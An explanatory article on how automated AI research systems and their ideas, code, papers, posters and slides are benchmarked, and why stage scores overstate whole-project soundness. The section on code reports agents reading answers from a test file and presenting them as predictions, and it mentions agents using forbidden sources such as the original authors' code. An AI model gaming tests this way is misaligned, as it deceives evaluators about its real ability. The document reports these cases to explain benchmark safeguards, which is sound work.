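# Evaluating automated research across ideas, code, papers and slides, and over long projects

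## What automated research systems produce and what a benchmark measures

Automated research systems use a large language model to carry out some or all of a scientific project. They propose a question, write and run code, analyse the results and write a paper. Some also turn a paper into a poster or slides. Most of them work on machine learning, where experiments need only a computer, and their output is already large. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments up to June 2026, cites a system named FARS that ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers, about one every 2.3 hours. Nobody can check papers closely at that pace, so the field relies on benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed way of scoring.

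Such a system is built around a research agent, a language model that plans and acts over many steps with tools such as a code runner and web search. The scaffold is the software around the model that provides its tools, memory, instructions and the loop it works in. A test of an agent always tests the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so the score doesn't measure the model alone. The workspace is the folder that the agent fills with code, data, logs and result files as it works. The trajectory is the step-by-step record of what the agent did, and an artifact is anything the project produces, from an idea to a slide.

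### The AI Scientist

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist with academic researchers in Britain and Canada. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the system's work into four phases. First, the system builds an archive of ideas within a subfield that the user names. Each idea has a title, a rationale and an experimental plan, and the system searches the literature to discard ideas too close to existing work. Second, it runs experiments and plots the results. Third, it fills in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and plots, with 20 rounds of searching for papers to cite. Fourth, an automated reviewer, itself a language model, grades the manuscript.

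The experimental phase is the most elaborate. The preprint of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) (the same paper, with its authors in another order and a long supplement) describes how this phase runs when the system has no human-written code to start from. The system gets a basic version working, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and finishes with ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to find out what it contributes. Within each step, it builds a tree of attempts. The system marks an attempt as buggy if it crashes or if a second model, which can read images, finds a misleading or badly labelled plot. It then repairs buggy attempts or refines working ones. At the end of the step, a language model picks the most promising attempt as the starting point for the next.

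A handoff is the point where one stage's artifact becomes the next stage's input. The AI Scientist passes the idea to the experiments as a structured file with the hypothesis, the set-up and the measures of success. A language model then summarises the full record of results into a journal for the writing phase. Yamada and colleagues present this journal as a way to keep the paper tied to the experiments. It probably helps, but it also means that much of the text is based on a summary of the evidence rather than on the logs.

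In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers, with the organisers' consent, to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew all three, as it had planned from the start, but the organisers said they would probably have accepted the highest-scoring one. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged that none of its three papers met the main conference's standard. The result also reflects the models of 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken.

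The system wrote the whole accepted paper without human edits, but people chose which of its outputs went forward. According to Yamada and colleagues, they picked one idea out of 25, one experimental attempt out of 8 and one write-up out of 24. The reviewers' scores therefore reflect a best-of-k result (the best of several attempts) and are weak evidence of the quality of a typical one.

The paper had also passed that selection with a flaw in its code. It tested whether an extra penalty during training would help a neural network generalise to arithmetic expressions it had not been trained on, and reported that it did not. When the team examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, so those examples could not test generalisation to new expressions. Neither of the two reviews that the team reprints mentions this overlap. One review says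 the penalty acted on the network's hidden state, but the code applied it to the input embeddings (the numerical form in which the network receives its input). The paper's unclear description made this mistake easy to make.

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, grades systems from L0 (humans do everything) to L4 (the AI completes the whole research cycle by itself). It places The AI Scientist at L2, where the AI executes and people verify. A system reaches L3 only when it can make credible progress without a person inspecting every consequential step; connecting more stages does not raise its grade.

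### The research lifecycle

The AI Scientist stops at a reviewed manuscript, but a research project usually goes further. Kong and colleagues divide the research lifecycle, from first idea to public presentation, into four phases and eight stages.

| Phase | Stage | Artifacts it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | 1. Idea generation | Hypotheses and research plans |
| | 2. Literature review | An organised account of earlier work |
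| | 3. Coding and experiments | Code, runs, logs and results |
| | 4. Tables and figures | Plots, tables and diagrams |
| Writing | 5. Paper writing | The manuscript |
| Validation | 6. Peer review | Reviews with criticisms and scores |
| | 7. Rebuttal and revision | Replies to reviewers and a revised manuscript |
| Dissemination | 8. Conversion to other formats | Posters, slides, videos, web pages and interactive versions |

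The stages happen only roughly in this order. A reviewer who wants another baseline or a corrected plot sends the project from stage 7 back to stages 3, 4 and 5, and authors can return to the manuscript when a slide exposes an ambiguity. Even human researchers often leave these loops unfinished. Kong and colleagues cite an audit of ICLR 2025 in which authors made an average of 11.8 promises per paper in their replies to reviewers and left about a quarter of them unfulfilled in the final version. Current rebuttal systems can draft the reply but generally cannot run the new experiment a reviewer requests.

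Most systems that claim to work end to end cover creation and writing, but few do much validation, and most leave out slides and posters. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by the phases they cover, the artifacts they produce, and how their principal claims are verified. Two systems can cover the same phases and produce the same artifacts but differ in whether anything supports the claims in their papers.

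### The parts of a benchmark

Every benchmark sets a task, supplies materials, passes evidence to a grader, and turns the grader's verdicts into a score. Each attempt at a task is a trial. A model's output varies between trials, so careful testers run several.

*ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, sets these parts out unusually explicitly. It has 40 tasks from ten fields, each built from a published paper, and it writes a task as

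$$\tau = (q, \mathcal{L}, \mathcal{D}, p^{\star}, \mathcal{A}).$$

The agent receives the task description $q$, the related literature $\mathcal{L}$ and the raw data $\mathcal{D}$. It cannot access the original paper $p^{\star}$ or the grading materials $\mathcal{A}$. It must return $y = (\pi, o, r)$, where $\pi$ is the code and its execution, $o$ is the intermediate results and figures, and $r$ is the final report. In one astronomy task, the agent has to work out what black holes imply about certain hypothetical, extremely light particles. It receives 10,000 samples of the possible mass and spin of one black hole, 1,838 samples for another, and four earlier papers as background.

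A hidden test is a check that the agent cannot read while it works. An agent that knew the criteria could aim to meet them without doing the research. The hidden material in *ResearchClawBench* includes a rubric, a list of criteria that the grader marks separately. In the astronomy task, reading in and summarising the samples correctly has a weight of 0.20, and deriving the curve that shows which particle masses the data exclude has a weight of 0.30.

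Rubrics can grow very large. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, gave agents 20 machine-learning papers and asked them to reproduce the results with code written from scratch. Their rubrics, which they wrote together with an author of each paper, contain 8,316 individual criteria in the form of trees. At the tips of a tree each criterion gets 1 or 0. Every branch above takes the weighted average of the items below it,

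$$s_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

and the value at the root is the score. If a branch holds two criteria with weights 2 and 1 and the submission meets only the first, the branch scores two thirds.

The evidence deserves as much attention as the criteria, because it settles which errors a grader could find at all. When an agent finishes a *PaperBench* task, the testers copy its code to a fresh machine and run it there, which separates real results from numbers that the agent typed in beforehand. What the grader then receives depends on the criterion:

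- Whether the code implements a method correctly: the documentation, the source code and the script that runs everything.
- Whether an experiment actually ran: the same files, plus the log of the fresh run.
- Whether a result matches the original paper: the documentation, the script, the log and the output files, but not the source code.

A grader who checks only the last kind of criterion can confirm that the right number came out but cannot tell whether the code computed it correctly, which is one reason to include the other two kinds. Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version that grades the code without running it. For o1, an OpenAI model of the time, scores on the two versions correlated only weakly (r = 0.48). The workshop reviewers of The AI Scientist's paper similarly could not see that its training and test data overlapped, because they judged the manuscript and the overlap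 was in the code.

Anthropic makes a related distinction between the transcript (its word for the trajectory) and the outcome. A booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

The grader can be a program, a person or another language model. Programs are fast and repeatable, and they suit code. In SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. But programs also tend to reject valid answers in a form that nobody anticipated. Human experts handle such answers better but cost far more, since one *PaperBench* submission can take an expert tens of hours to grade. This expense makes an automated judge, a language model that grades another system's work, appealing. *PaperBench* reports that its judge costs about $66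 per submission, though how far to trust such a judge is a separate question.

The same score can mean different things on different benchmarks. A *PaperBench* score of 50% means that the submission met half of the weighted criteria. On *ResearchClawBench*, 50 points means that the agent's work is about as strong as the original paper, and higher scores are for work that goes beyond it. Some scoring rules also contain a gate, a condition that must be met in full before any other merit counts. Starace and colleagues used a gate against copying, and gave zero to the 10 of their 646 runs in which the agent had used forbidden sources, such as the original authors' code.

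### A small project, and what a good score leaves out

Suppose a laboratory asks a research agent to propose a new training schedule, a rule that sets how large a correction a model makes at each training step. The agent must also test whether the schedule helps small language models, write a paper about it and make five slides for a talk. At the end, the workspace holds a one-page proposal, the training code, a log for every run, a results file, a figure, the paper and the slides. The paper's main claim is that the new schedule lowers the error rate on a held-out test from 20% to 18%.

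Suppose the code trains the models on the new schedule for longer than those on the old one. The proposal is original, the code runs cleanly, the paper copies its numbers correctly and the slides match the paper, yet the main claim has no support, because the extra training might explain the whole gain. Or suppose the comparison is fair but the 18% comes from the best of twenty runs, a fact that the paper mentions once and the slides leave out.

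Nearly everything in that folder could score well on a single-output benchmark, which scores one kind of artifact without checking the stages before or after it. A lifecycle evaluation scores the project as a whole, including whether its artifacts agree with one another. Checking for agreement would expose the slides that dropped the twenty runs. An evaluator also needs provenance, a recorded link from each reported claim to the run that produced it, to find the run behind the 18%. Neither would be enough to reveal the unequal training times, because that fault is in the design of the experiment, and the artifacts still agree and every number has a source. Kong and colleagues found no benchmark that follows the full chain from idea to slides while keeping such links intact. An evaluation must therefore measure more than the quality of each piece to establish that a project is sound.

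## How ideas, code, papers and slides are each scored

Graders can use only the evidence that exists when an artifact is produced. An idea has no results yet, so graders have to guess how it will turn out. They can run code, compare a paper with its sources, and check whether readers learn anything from a poster. Each check produces a different kind of score and misses different faults.

### Ideas

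The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an idea's novelty (how it differs from existing work), its feasibility (whether someone could carry out its steps) and its value (how much the result would matter). Experts can rate all three. The survey describes a study by Si and colleagues, involving 104 researchers, that compared human and AI ideas about prompting language models, with 49 proposals in each group. Si and colleagues put every proposal into the same style, and the reviewers did not know which were AI-generated. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel and found no significant difference in feasibility. The comparison was not quite even, because the AI system generated many ideas and submitted a selection, while each person wrote one. Ratings at this stage are also only forecasts, and Kong and colleagues note that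 generated ideas often look weaker once implemented.

Because experts are slow and expensive, *AI Idea Bench 2025* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with published papers and a language model, DeepSeek V3. The benchmark uses 3,495 AI conference papers that appeared after October 3, 2023, the training cutoff of the model under test, so the model could not have trained on them. It pairs each of these target papers with five earlier papers that inspired it. The system under test receives the topic and those five papers, and proposes a motivation and an experimental plan. DeepSeek V3 then rates from 0 to 5 how closely the proposal resembles the target paper. A high rating means that the proposal is close to an idea that a leading conference accepted, so a good idea that differs from the target paper's gets a low rating.

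Qiu and colleagues also wanted a feasibility score that did not rest on a model's opinion. They split each proposal into its smallest concepts, search for papers on each concept and count the citations, on the theory that a step with influential papers behind it is more likely to work. A paper with $x$ citations in a year gets an influence of

$$I(x) = 1 - e^{-x/50},$$

so 35 citations give 0.50 and 100 give 0.86. The curve flattens, which stops one famous paper from swamping the others. Recent citations count in full, older ones count for less, and the feasibility of the idea is the average influence of all the papers that the search returns.

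This measures how influential the related literature is. As Zhang, Zhou and colleagues object, it does not test whether a method from that literature applies to the step in question, or whether the steps fit together. Qiu and colleagues do not report comparing the score with anyone's independent judgment of feasibility. In the earlier example of a new training schedule for small language models, the proposal would score well even if the laboratory had no computers to run it on, because training schedules, language models and held-out tests all have heavily cited papers, while an easy method from an obscure paper would score poorly.

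The published results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Of the three systems that wrote full plans, an early version of The AI Scientist had the lowest overall feasibility, at 0.121, and AI-Researcher had the highest, at 0.168. But The AI Scientist had the highest feasibility per step, at 0.0170 compared with 0.0097 for AI-Researcher, and Qiu and colleagues take the per-step score as a sign of sound method. Dividing the overall score by the per-step score gives about 7 for The AI Scientist and about 17 for AI-Researcher. If those are the numbers of steps, The AI Scientist's higher per-step score may only reflect shorter plans.

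Their novelty score multiplies the citation count of recent papers on the topic by one plus the idea's distance from those papers, then divides by one plus the idea's distance from older papers. As printed, the formula gives a lower novelty score to ideas further from older work, which is backwards unless "distance" here means similarity. The citation count also depends on the topic, not the idea, which may be why all the systems scored so close together, between 24.7 and 26.1.

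Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe a more transparent method, which finds the ten papers closest to an idea and assesses the idea's novelty against them. It agreed with expert labels on 81% of 32 test ideas, though this is a small sample. An expert who disagrees with a verdict can look at the ten papers.

Such ratings would be most useful if they predicted which ideas work. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-Bench*, had the data to check. They took seven competitions from machine-learning conferences, in which entrants had, for example, to predict rainfall from satellite data or make a trained model forget part of what it had learned. An agent starts from working baseline code, changes the method and tries its versions on development data. The testers then run the best version on data hidden from the agent and compute

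$$s' = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{agent}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{top human}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

The baseline gets 0 and the top human entry gets 100. The strongest agent, which used an experimental Gemini model from late 2024, averaged 9.3, even though the testers kept the best of eight attempts at each task.

The testers had OpenAI's o1 explain the idea behind each finished program and then score it from 1 to 5 on innovativeness and four other qualities. Across the working solutions, the Spearman correlation between innovativeness and effectiveness was −0.06, on a scale from 1 (the two rankings agree completely) to −1 (one is the reverse of the other). A value this close to zero means o1's innovativeness scores would not have helped pick out the solutions that performed well.

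o1 may still have judged novelty correctly, because many original ideas fail. As Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also point out, this means that novelty ratings can't be checked against effectiveness. The correlation comes from one judge and seven competitions, and on most of them the agents made so little progress that there was little success to predict. o1 also rated ideas that it had reconstructed from code after the agent had finished experimenting, so the result is only indirect evidence about proposals that nobody has tried.

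Poor implementation probably blurred the relationship as well. When the testers gave GPT-4o ideas from leading papers and top competition entries, it averaged 3.5, compared with 5.4 when it used its own ideas, although over repeated attempts the human ideas did raise the chance that at least one would succeed. The human ideas had already worked for people, so they are very unlikely to be the reason for the lower average. A measured result always reflects both the idea and the skill of whoever implemented it.

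### Code

Running a program shows whether it executes, but not whether its result is right or whether the analysis is defensible, meaning that a competent researcher could justify the choices in it.

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scores execution and success separately. Its 102 tasks come from 44 published papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geography and psychology, and each requires a complete Python program. Execution is valid if the program finishes without an error and saves its output under the right file name. Success depends on a criterion specific to the task. A model that predicts whether drugs are toxic has to reach a set accuracy on test data. An analysis of sleep recordings has to find nearly the same times of falling asleep and waking as the reference solution. A map of the areas that Toronto's fire stations cover has to score at least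 60 points when GPT-4o compares it with a reference picture.

The best of the main agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with a scaffold that let it run its program, read the error messages and try again. It reached 92.2% valid execution but only 32.4% success, even counting the best of three runs on each task. These figures are out of date as a measure of ability, but they still show how widely the two scores can differ. When the same model couldn't run its code, it achieved valid execution on only about half of the tasks. Error messages reveal crashes, but a program can prepare its data wrongly and still run without producing one. When human graders reviewed the programs, the data loading and processing stages best separated failures from successes.

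Valid execution and success can move in opposite directions. When Chen and colleagues added advice from experts in the field, the agent's valid execution fell from 92.2% to 86.3% while its success rose from 32.4% to 34.3%, so a team selecting agents by valid execution would have rejected the advice. Agents had sometimes written programs that ran but did nothing useful, such as drawing an empty figure. The advice led them to attempt the proper analysis with specialised tools, and they crashed more often.

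Agents can earn points without doing the work being tested. In early trials, Chen and colleagues saw agents read the correct answers from the test file and report them as predictions, which would have produced a perfect result without any model. They replaced the test answers with dummy values to prevent this. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues give a subtler case from DiscoveryBench, which scores the hypothesis that an agent draws from a dataset. Llama 3 scored 12.1 when it could analyse the data with code and 11.5 when it had no data, so most of its score evidently came from the wording of the question and the descriptions that accompanied it.

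To judge whether an analysis is defensible, a grader has to examine the choices inside it. BLADE, a benchmark that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also discuss, compares an agent's choice of variables, data transformations and statistical model with decisions that experts consider reasonable. Agents often wrote analyses that ran but covered few of the experts' combinations of decisions. A sound choice that none of the experts thought of gets no credit. Chen and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when their human graders used rubrics based on a single reference program. In one case, the reference program used a neural network and the agent used a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees). Both reached the required accuracy, but a grader could easily mark the agent down for the difference.

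Scores on research code have risen quickly since then. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best result on MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. *ScienceAgentBench* is a poor guide to present ability because the results on its public leaderboard are old. The *ScienceAgentBench Leaderboard* has OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 in first place with 33.3%, a score also reported in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). Chen and colleagues had already reported 42.2% for the older o1-preview, but that was the best of three runs, while o3's score comes from one.

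*ScienceIDE* (autumn 2026) has 85 difficult tasks in which an agent must repair or extend scientific software of 10,000 to 100,000 lines within an hour. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on 67.1% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 64.6% and OpenAI's Astra on 63.1%. The order of the three is uncertain because Fable had only one attempt per task and the ranges for Opus and Astra overlap.

*PaperBenchX* (2026) tests something closer to a whole study, with 93 tasks in which agents reproduce published research from several disciplines. GPT-6 Astra earned 59.1% of the available partial credit, the highest of any model, but passed the 90% mark that counts as full reproduction on only 13 tasks (14.0%). It scored 72.7% for modelling, 69.4% for execution and 52.8% for validation, which suggests that agents now find it harder to confirm a result than to produce something that runs. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest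 execution score, 71.2%, but scored only 45.3% for validation. There is still a gap between producing work that runs and getting correct results, though it has narrowed since 2024.

A pass still means different things on different tests. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), benchmarks that ask agents to replicate published work use one of three checks: whether the submission meets a rubric, whether its output matches the expected output, or whether the repository runs. A rubric can include whether the analysis is sound. The other two checks would pass the program that trained one group of models for longer than the other, as long as it ran and produced the expected error rate.

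### Papers

A paper is mostly prose, and language models write good prose, so a grader who sees only the text is easy to satisfy. *SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with survey articles, which review the literature on a subject. Four systems wrote surveys on 20 computer science topics, and a language model graded the surveys from 1 to 5 for coverage, depth, focus, coherence and fluency.

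When the judge saw each survey by itself, nearly all of them scored close to 5. Surveys by human experts averaged 4.94, and those by the SurveyForge system averaged a perfect 5.00. When the judge went through the text section by section, the human surveys came last at 4.67, and their lowest mark was for fluency. Sun and colleagues then gave the judge a good human survey on the same topic for comparison and fixed the human score at 5. The machine-written surveys dropped to between 4.03 and 4.42. The highest-scoring were by OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports.

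They then tested what a reader could learn from the surveys. A model wrote questions and answers based on technical passages in the human surveys. A second model tried to answer the questions using only passages retrieved from the machine-written survey, and had to identify those that supported its answer. An answer without sufficient evidence scored zero, however plausible it sounded. On a scale where the human survey counts as 10, Deep Research scored 1.97. LLM×MapReduce-V2, a system built for writing surveys, scored 3.19, although the judge had rated its content slightly lower than Deep Research's (4.20 against 4.42).

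The quiz score of 1.97 is strong evidence that the content ratings missed a lack of detail, but much weaker evidence of how useful the surveys would be to a reader with other questions. The quiz questions came from the human surveys, so they favour details that the human writers chose to include. One asks how the tiles and pixels in a rendering method correspond to the structure of CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics chips, and a good survey might never cover that. Sun and colleagues also told Deep Research not to consult existing surveys, to stop it from copying them, which kept it away from the most likely source of the answers. The answering model saw only the text that the retrieval step found, so it may have missed answers elsewhere in the survey. On general questions that suit any topic, such as how the field developed or how its main algorithms work, Deep Research did best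 in five of seven categories.

Neither of these scores measures whether the citations support the text. A survey can do well on one of fluency, citation support and usefulness and badly on another, because each is judged differently. A judge can rate fluency from the text alone, but checking a citation means opening the cited work to see whether it supports the sentence. Usefulness depends on what a particular reader wants to know. A survey made up of safe generalities can be fluent and correctly cited but contain nothing new to a specialist. Another might include the details that the specialist needs but attribute them to the wrong papers.

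Citation scores also need careful reading, because similar names can refer to different calculations. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues point out that citation recall in AutoSurvey, one of the systems Sun and colleagues tested, covers only sentences that contain a citation, so a false claim without one can't lower the score. The SurGE benchmark checks citations using titles and abstracts, which can't confirm a claim about a detail in the body of a paper. In the GREP benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini at first had a pass rate of 20% for faithfulness. A section passed only if every citation in it did, and some failed merely because the software could not read the citation format, so the score doesn't mean that 80% of the citations were wrong.

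Even perfect citations support only a paper's claims about other people's work. Results from its own new experiments have to match its code and logs, which none of these graders saw.

### Figures, posters and slides

A generated diagram can look better than the original but show something slightly different. *PaperBanana* (Zhu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that draws method diagrams for machine-learning papers, and tests it on 292 cases from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the description of the method, the caption, the new diagram and the original human-drawn one. It decides which diagram is better on faithfulness, conciseness, readability and aesthetics. A win for the system counts as 100, a tie as 50 and a loss as 0, so the human diagrams have a score of 50 by definition.

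PaperBanana scored 60.2 overall, which means it beat the human diagrams more often than it lost to them. It got 80.7 for conciseness, 72.1 for aesthetics and 51.4 for readability, but only 45.8 for faithfulness. Zhu and colleagues base the overall score on faithfulness and readability and use the other two qualities to break ties, rather than averaging all four. They give faithfulness and readability priority on the principle that a picture should above all show the truth. But if a diagram loses on faithfulness and wins on readability, the two cancel out, and conciseness and aesthetics decide the result. An attractive diagram that misrepresents the method can therefore still get the full 100 points.

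PaperBanana's experiments show a trade-off between the conciseness and faithfulness of its diagrams. The system has a component that adjusts a diagram's style before drawing it. Without the final rounds of correction, adding this component raised conciseness from 61.7 to 79.2 but cut faithfulness from 39.2 to 30.7. Three rounds of criticism and redrawing then raised faithfulness to 45.8. Scoring only the diagrams' appearance would have missed the loss of faithfulness caused by the styling.

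PaperBanana's score also depends heavily on who tests it. In October 2026, *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reported that the best version of PaperBanana scored 25.0 overall and 18.5 for faithfulness on the same benchmark. The paper's own system, AutoIllustrate, scored 37.5, also below the human level. Differences in the judge or in the version of PaperBanana may explain part of the drop from 60.2. Neither PaperBanana score is a neutral measurement, because both teams were testing systems of their own, and Zhu and colleagues used the same model to plan and judge the diagrams.

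A poster has to compress a whole paper into a page. *Paper2Poster* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) pairs 100 conference papers with their authors' posters. The papers averaged about 12,000 words and the posters fewer than 800. For each paper, OpenAI's o3 wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, half about details in the text and half about the broader meaning. Six models that can read images then answered the questions using only the poster.

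The authors' posters scored 59.15 out of 100 on this quiz. PosterAgent, the system that Pang and colleagues had built, scored 58.21 in its GPT-4o version. Giving the readers the full paper brought the score to only 66.12. Since wordy posters could win such a quiz by cramming in text, Pang and colleagues adjusted the raw score $s_r$ for length:

$$s_a = s_r\left(1 + \frac{1}{\max(1, L/W)}\right).$$

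Here $L$ is the length of the poster's text and $W$ is the median length of the authors' posters. The adjustment doubles the score of a poster no longer than the median and multiplies the score of one twice that length by 1.5. After the adjustment, PosterAgent's posters scored 116.13 and the authors' posters scored 111.78.

PosterAgent's lead comes entirely from the adjustment, which almost exactly doubled its score but raised the score of the authors' posters by a factor of about 1.89. Because $W$ is the median length of the authors' posters, about half of them are longer than $W$ and lose part of the bonus. Rewarding brevity is reasonable, but the claim that a machine made better posters than the authors depends on how much weight brevity gets, and that weight is an assumption built into the formula.

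The questions about broader meaning do little to separate good posters from bad ones. Pang and colleagues had GPT-4o draw posters directly as images. From a distance, these resembled the authors' posters more than any other system's did, but the small text was often garbled, and a judge gave them 1.77 out of 5 for information. Readers still scored 60.43 on the broader questions, close to the 63.37 for the authors' own posters. The gap was wider on questions about details, at 39.93 against 54.93. A model can probably answer many of the broader questions from the title and general knowledge. *Any2Poster* (2026) addresses this in a later version of the quiz by requiring the reader either to name the region of the poster that supports its answer or to say that the poster does not contain enough information.

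Even a well-designed quiz can only show that certain facts can be found on the poster. A false statement can lower the score only if a question touches on it. It is also unclear how well the six models stand in for people at a conference. Pang and colleagues compared them with one PhD student, who took the quiz for five papers. The student's scores followed a similar pattern to the models'. This is encouraging, but it is far too little evidence to establish that the quiz predicts what human visitors would learn.

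Slides are harder to test this way because the speaker supplies part of the content. A quiz answered from the deck alone would therefore favour crowded slides over the sparse ones that suit a good speaker. Pang and colleagues note that a poster must fit everything on one page, while a deck spreads its content over many slides with one message each. Rating those slides one at a time would miss a confusing order. Methods made for one format also don't work well for the other. When Pang and colleagues used PPTAgent, a slide generator, to make posters, it often left placeholder text or large blank areas, and its quiz score was the lowest of all, at 31.25.

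A fair test of slides would have to check them against the paper for omissions as well as errors. The training-schedule slides that left out the twenty runs would still get full marks for design if they had clear type, a tidy layout and a logical order. A quiz would reveal the omission only if it included a question about the number of runs.

### Why the scores cannot be averaged

The scores for ideas, code, papers and slides are hard to combine into one number for a research agent, because a point means something different on each scale and the score that matches human performance also differs.

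| Score | Source | What the number measures | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility of an idea | Qiu and colleagues | Average citation influence of related papers | None given |
| Effectiveness of a method | Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues | Share of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry | 100 |
| Success of a program | Chen and colleagues | Percentage of tasks that meet their criterion | None given |
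| Content of a survey | Sun and colleagues | A judge's rating beside a human survey | 5 |
| Quality of a diagram | Zhu and colleagues | Percentage of comparisons won, with ties as half | 50 |
| Information on a poster | Pang and colleagues | Quiz accuracy, adjusted for length | 111.78 |

Converting the scores to a common scale from 0 to 100 can be misleading. Deep Research's surveys, which scored 4.42 out of 5, would get 88, while PaperBanana's diagrams would stay at about 60. The surveys would then look much better than the diagrams, even though the judges rated the surveys below human-written ones and the diagrams above human-made ones.

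Dividing each score by its human level would correct that, but it would treat very different human baselines as equivalent. The baseline in *MLRC-Bench* is the winner of a research competition. For diagrams it is whoever drew the figure in a particular paper, and for posters it is the average of 100 sets of authors. Beating a typical conference poster is a much smaller achievement than beating a competition winner. The diagram score also counts how often a system wins but ignores the margin, so narrow wins count as much as large ones.

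The score that varies most also has the most influence on an average, whether or not it is the most important. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, every system scored between 4.97 and 5.00 for keeping to the topic, so that score could hardly affect the ranking. In the tests by Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, one agent had the best result on most tasks, but a score of −94.7 on another task brought its average below zero.

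Choosing weights still requires someone to decide how many points of readability on a poster make up for one failed reproduction, and none of these studies offers a basis for that decision. A conference visitor and an engineer who wants to build on the result would reasonably choose different weights. Even tests of the same kind of artifact can be hard to compare. *ResearchStudio-Reel* (2026) points out that some poster systems produce PowerPoint files and others web pages, and that several use a model's ratings only to evaluate finished posters, whereas its own system has a pass-or-fail check on how the poster renders.

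All the scores support some claim, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues arrange these claims in five levels. From weakest to strongest, the levels are a plausible appearance, correctness on a defined task, evidence that the process was sound, agreement with human judgment or practical benefit, and a real contribution to science. Most of the benchmarks in their comparison reach the second level. They say the levels are an aid to interpretation and not a validated scale of measurement, so two results at the second level still can't be added together.

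## Why good scores at each stage do not make a good project

A research project's final claim usually depends on every earlier stage, so a failure at one stage can invalidate it. Averaging the stage scores obscures this, because a high score at one stage can offset a low score at another. A system can therefore score well at every stage and still rarely produce a sound project.

### Averages and products

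Suppose a project has six stages, and let $S_i$ mean that stage $i$ is sound. The probability that the whole project is sound is

$$P(S_1,\ldots,S_6)=P(S_1)\times P(S_2\mid S_1)\times\cdots\times P(S_6\mid S_1,\ldots,S_5).$$

Each factor is the chance that a stage is sound given that all the stages before it were. A benchmark that supplies correct materials and tests one stage roughly estimates one of these factors, although real projects usually have messier materials.

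Suppose system A has a 0.85 chance of getting each of six stages right, regardless of how earlier stages went. System B always gets five of the stages right but has only a 0.30 chance on the remaining one.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stage score | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Weakest stage | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the whole project is sound | 0.38 | 0.30 |

System B has a higher mean score than System A but a lower chance of producing a sound project. The mean also doesn't show where each system needs to improve. Raising System B's weak stage to 0.85 would raise its chance of a sound project to 0.85, whereas making one of System A's stages perfect would raise its chance only from 0.38 to 0.44. To produce a sound project nine times out of ten, System A would have to get every stage right about 98% of the time.

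Tests of real agents show a similar gap. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of 11 research benchmarks from the Allen Institute for AI. Two of them, E2E-Bench and the harder E2E-Bench-Hard, each have 40 test tasks that run from a research question to a finished report. The agent receives a question about language technology and a detailed description of how to investigate it, and returns a report, its code and the other files it produced. A rubric lists the steps that a valid project needs, typically 10 to 15, and an automated judge marks each one as done or not done.

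The institute's agent Asta Panda completed an average of 70.5% of the steps on E2E-Bench but did not finish a single task. Another of its agents, Asta CodeScientist, averaged 65.3% and finished two tasks. On the harder set they averaged 68.2% and 64.5%, and each finished one task. Bragg and colleagues explain this by multiplying the success rates of the steps. If an agent has a 70% chance of completing each of ten steps, its chance of completing all ten is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. The counts are too small to show which agent finishes more projects, but they do show that an agent can complete about 70% of the steps and still finish almost no projects.

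Agents have improved since then, but the gap remains. Li, Yang and colleagues (*Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, 2026) report that their system, running on a DeepSeek model, averaged 81.6% on the harder tasks but finished only four of the 40. GPT-6 Astra's results on PaperBenchX show the same gap between partial credit and full reproduction.

### When failures cluster, and when agents repair them

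The figure of 0.38 for System A assumes that a failure at one stage doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. If all its failures fell on the same projects, 85% of its projects would be sound throughout. If no project had more than one failure, each of the six stages would spoil a different 15% of the projects, leaving only 10% sound. Stage scores of 0.85 are therefore compatible with any whole-project figure from 0.10 to 0.85. System B stays at 0.30 in every case because only one of its stages ever fails, so we can't tell from the stage scores alone which system is more reliable.

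Real failures often share a cause. On one task in the tests by Li and colleagues, the agent failed to obtain the required dataset and also missed the criteria for significance testing and cross-validation, which needed the data. A task on extracting medication details from clinical text required particular models that the agent could not use, and the agent met only 54% of the criteria. An average counts such a cause several times. The number of complete projects is less affected, because a project counts as incomplete only once, however many related failures it has.

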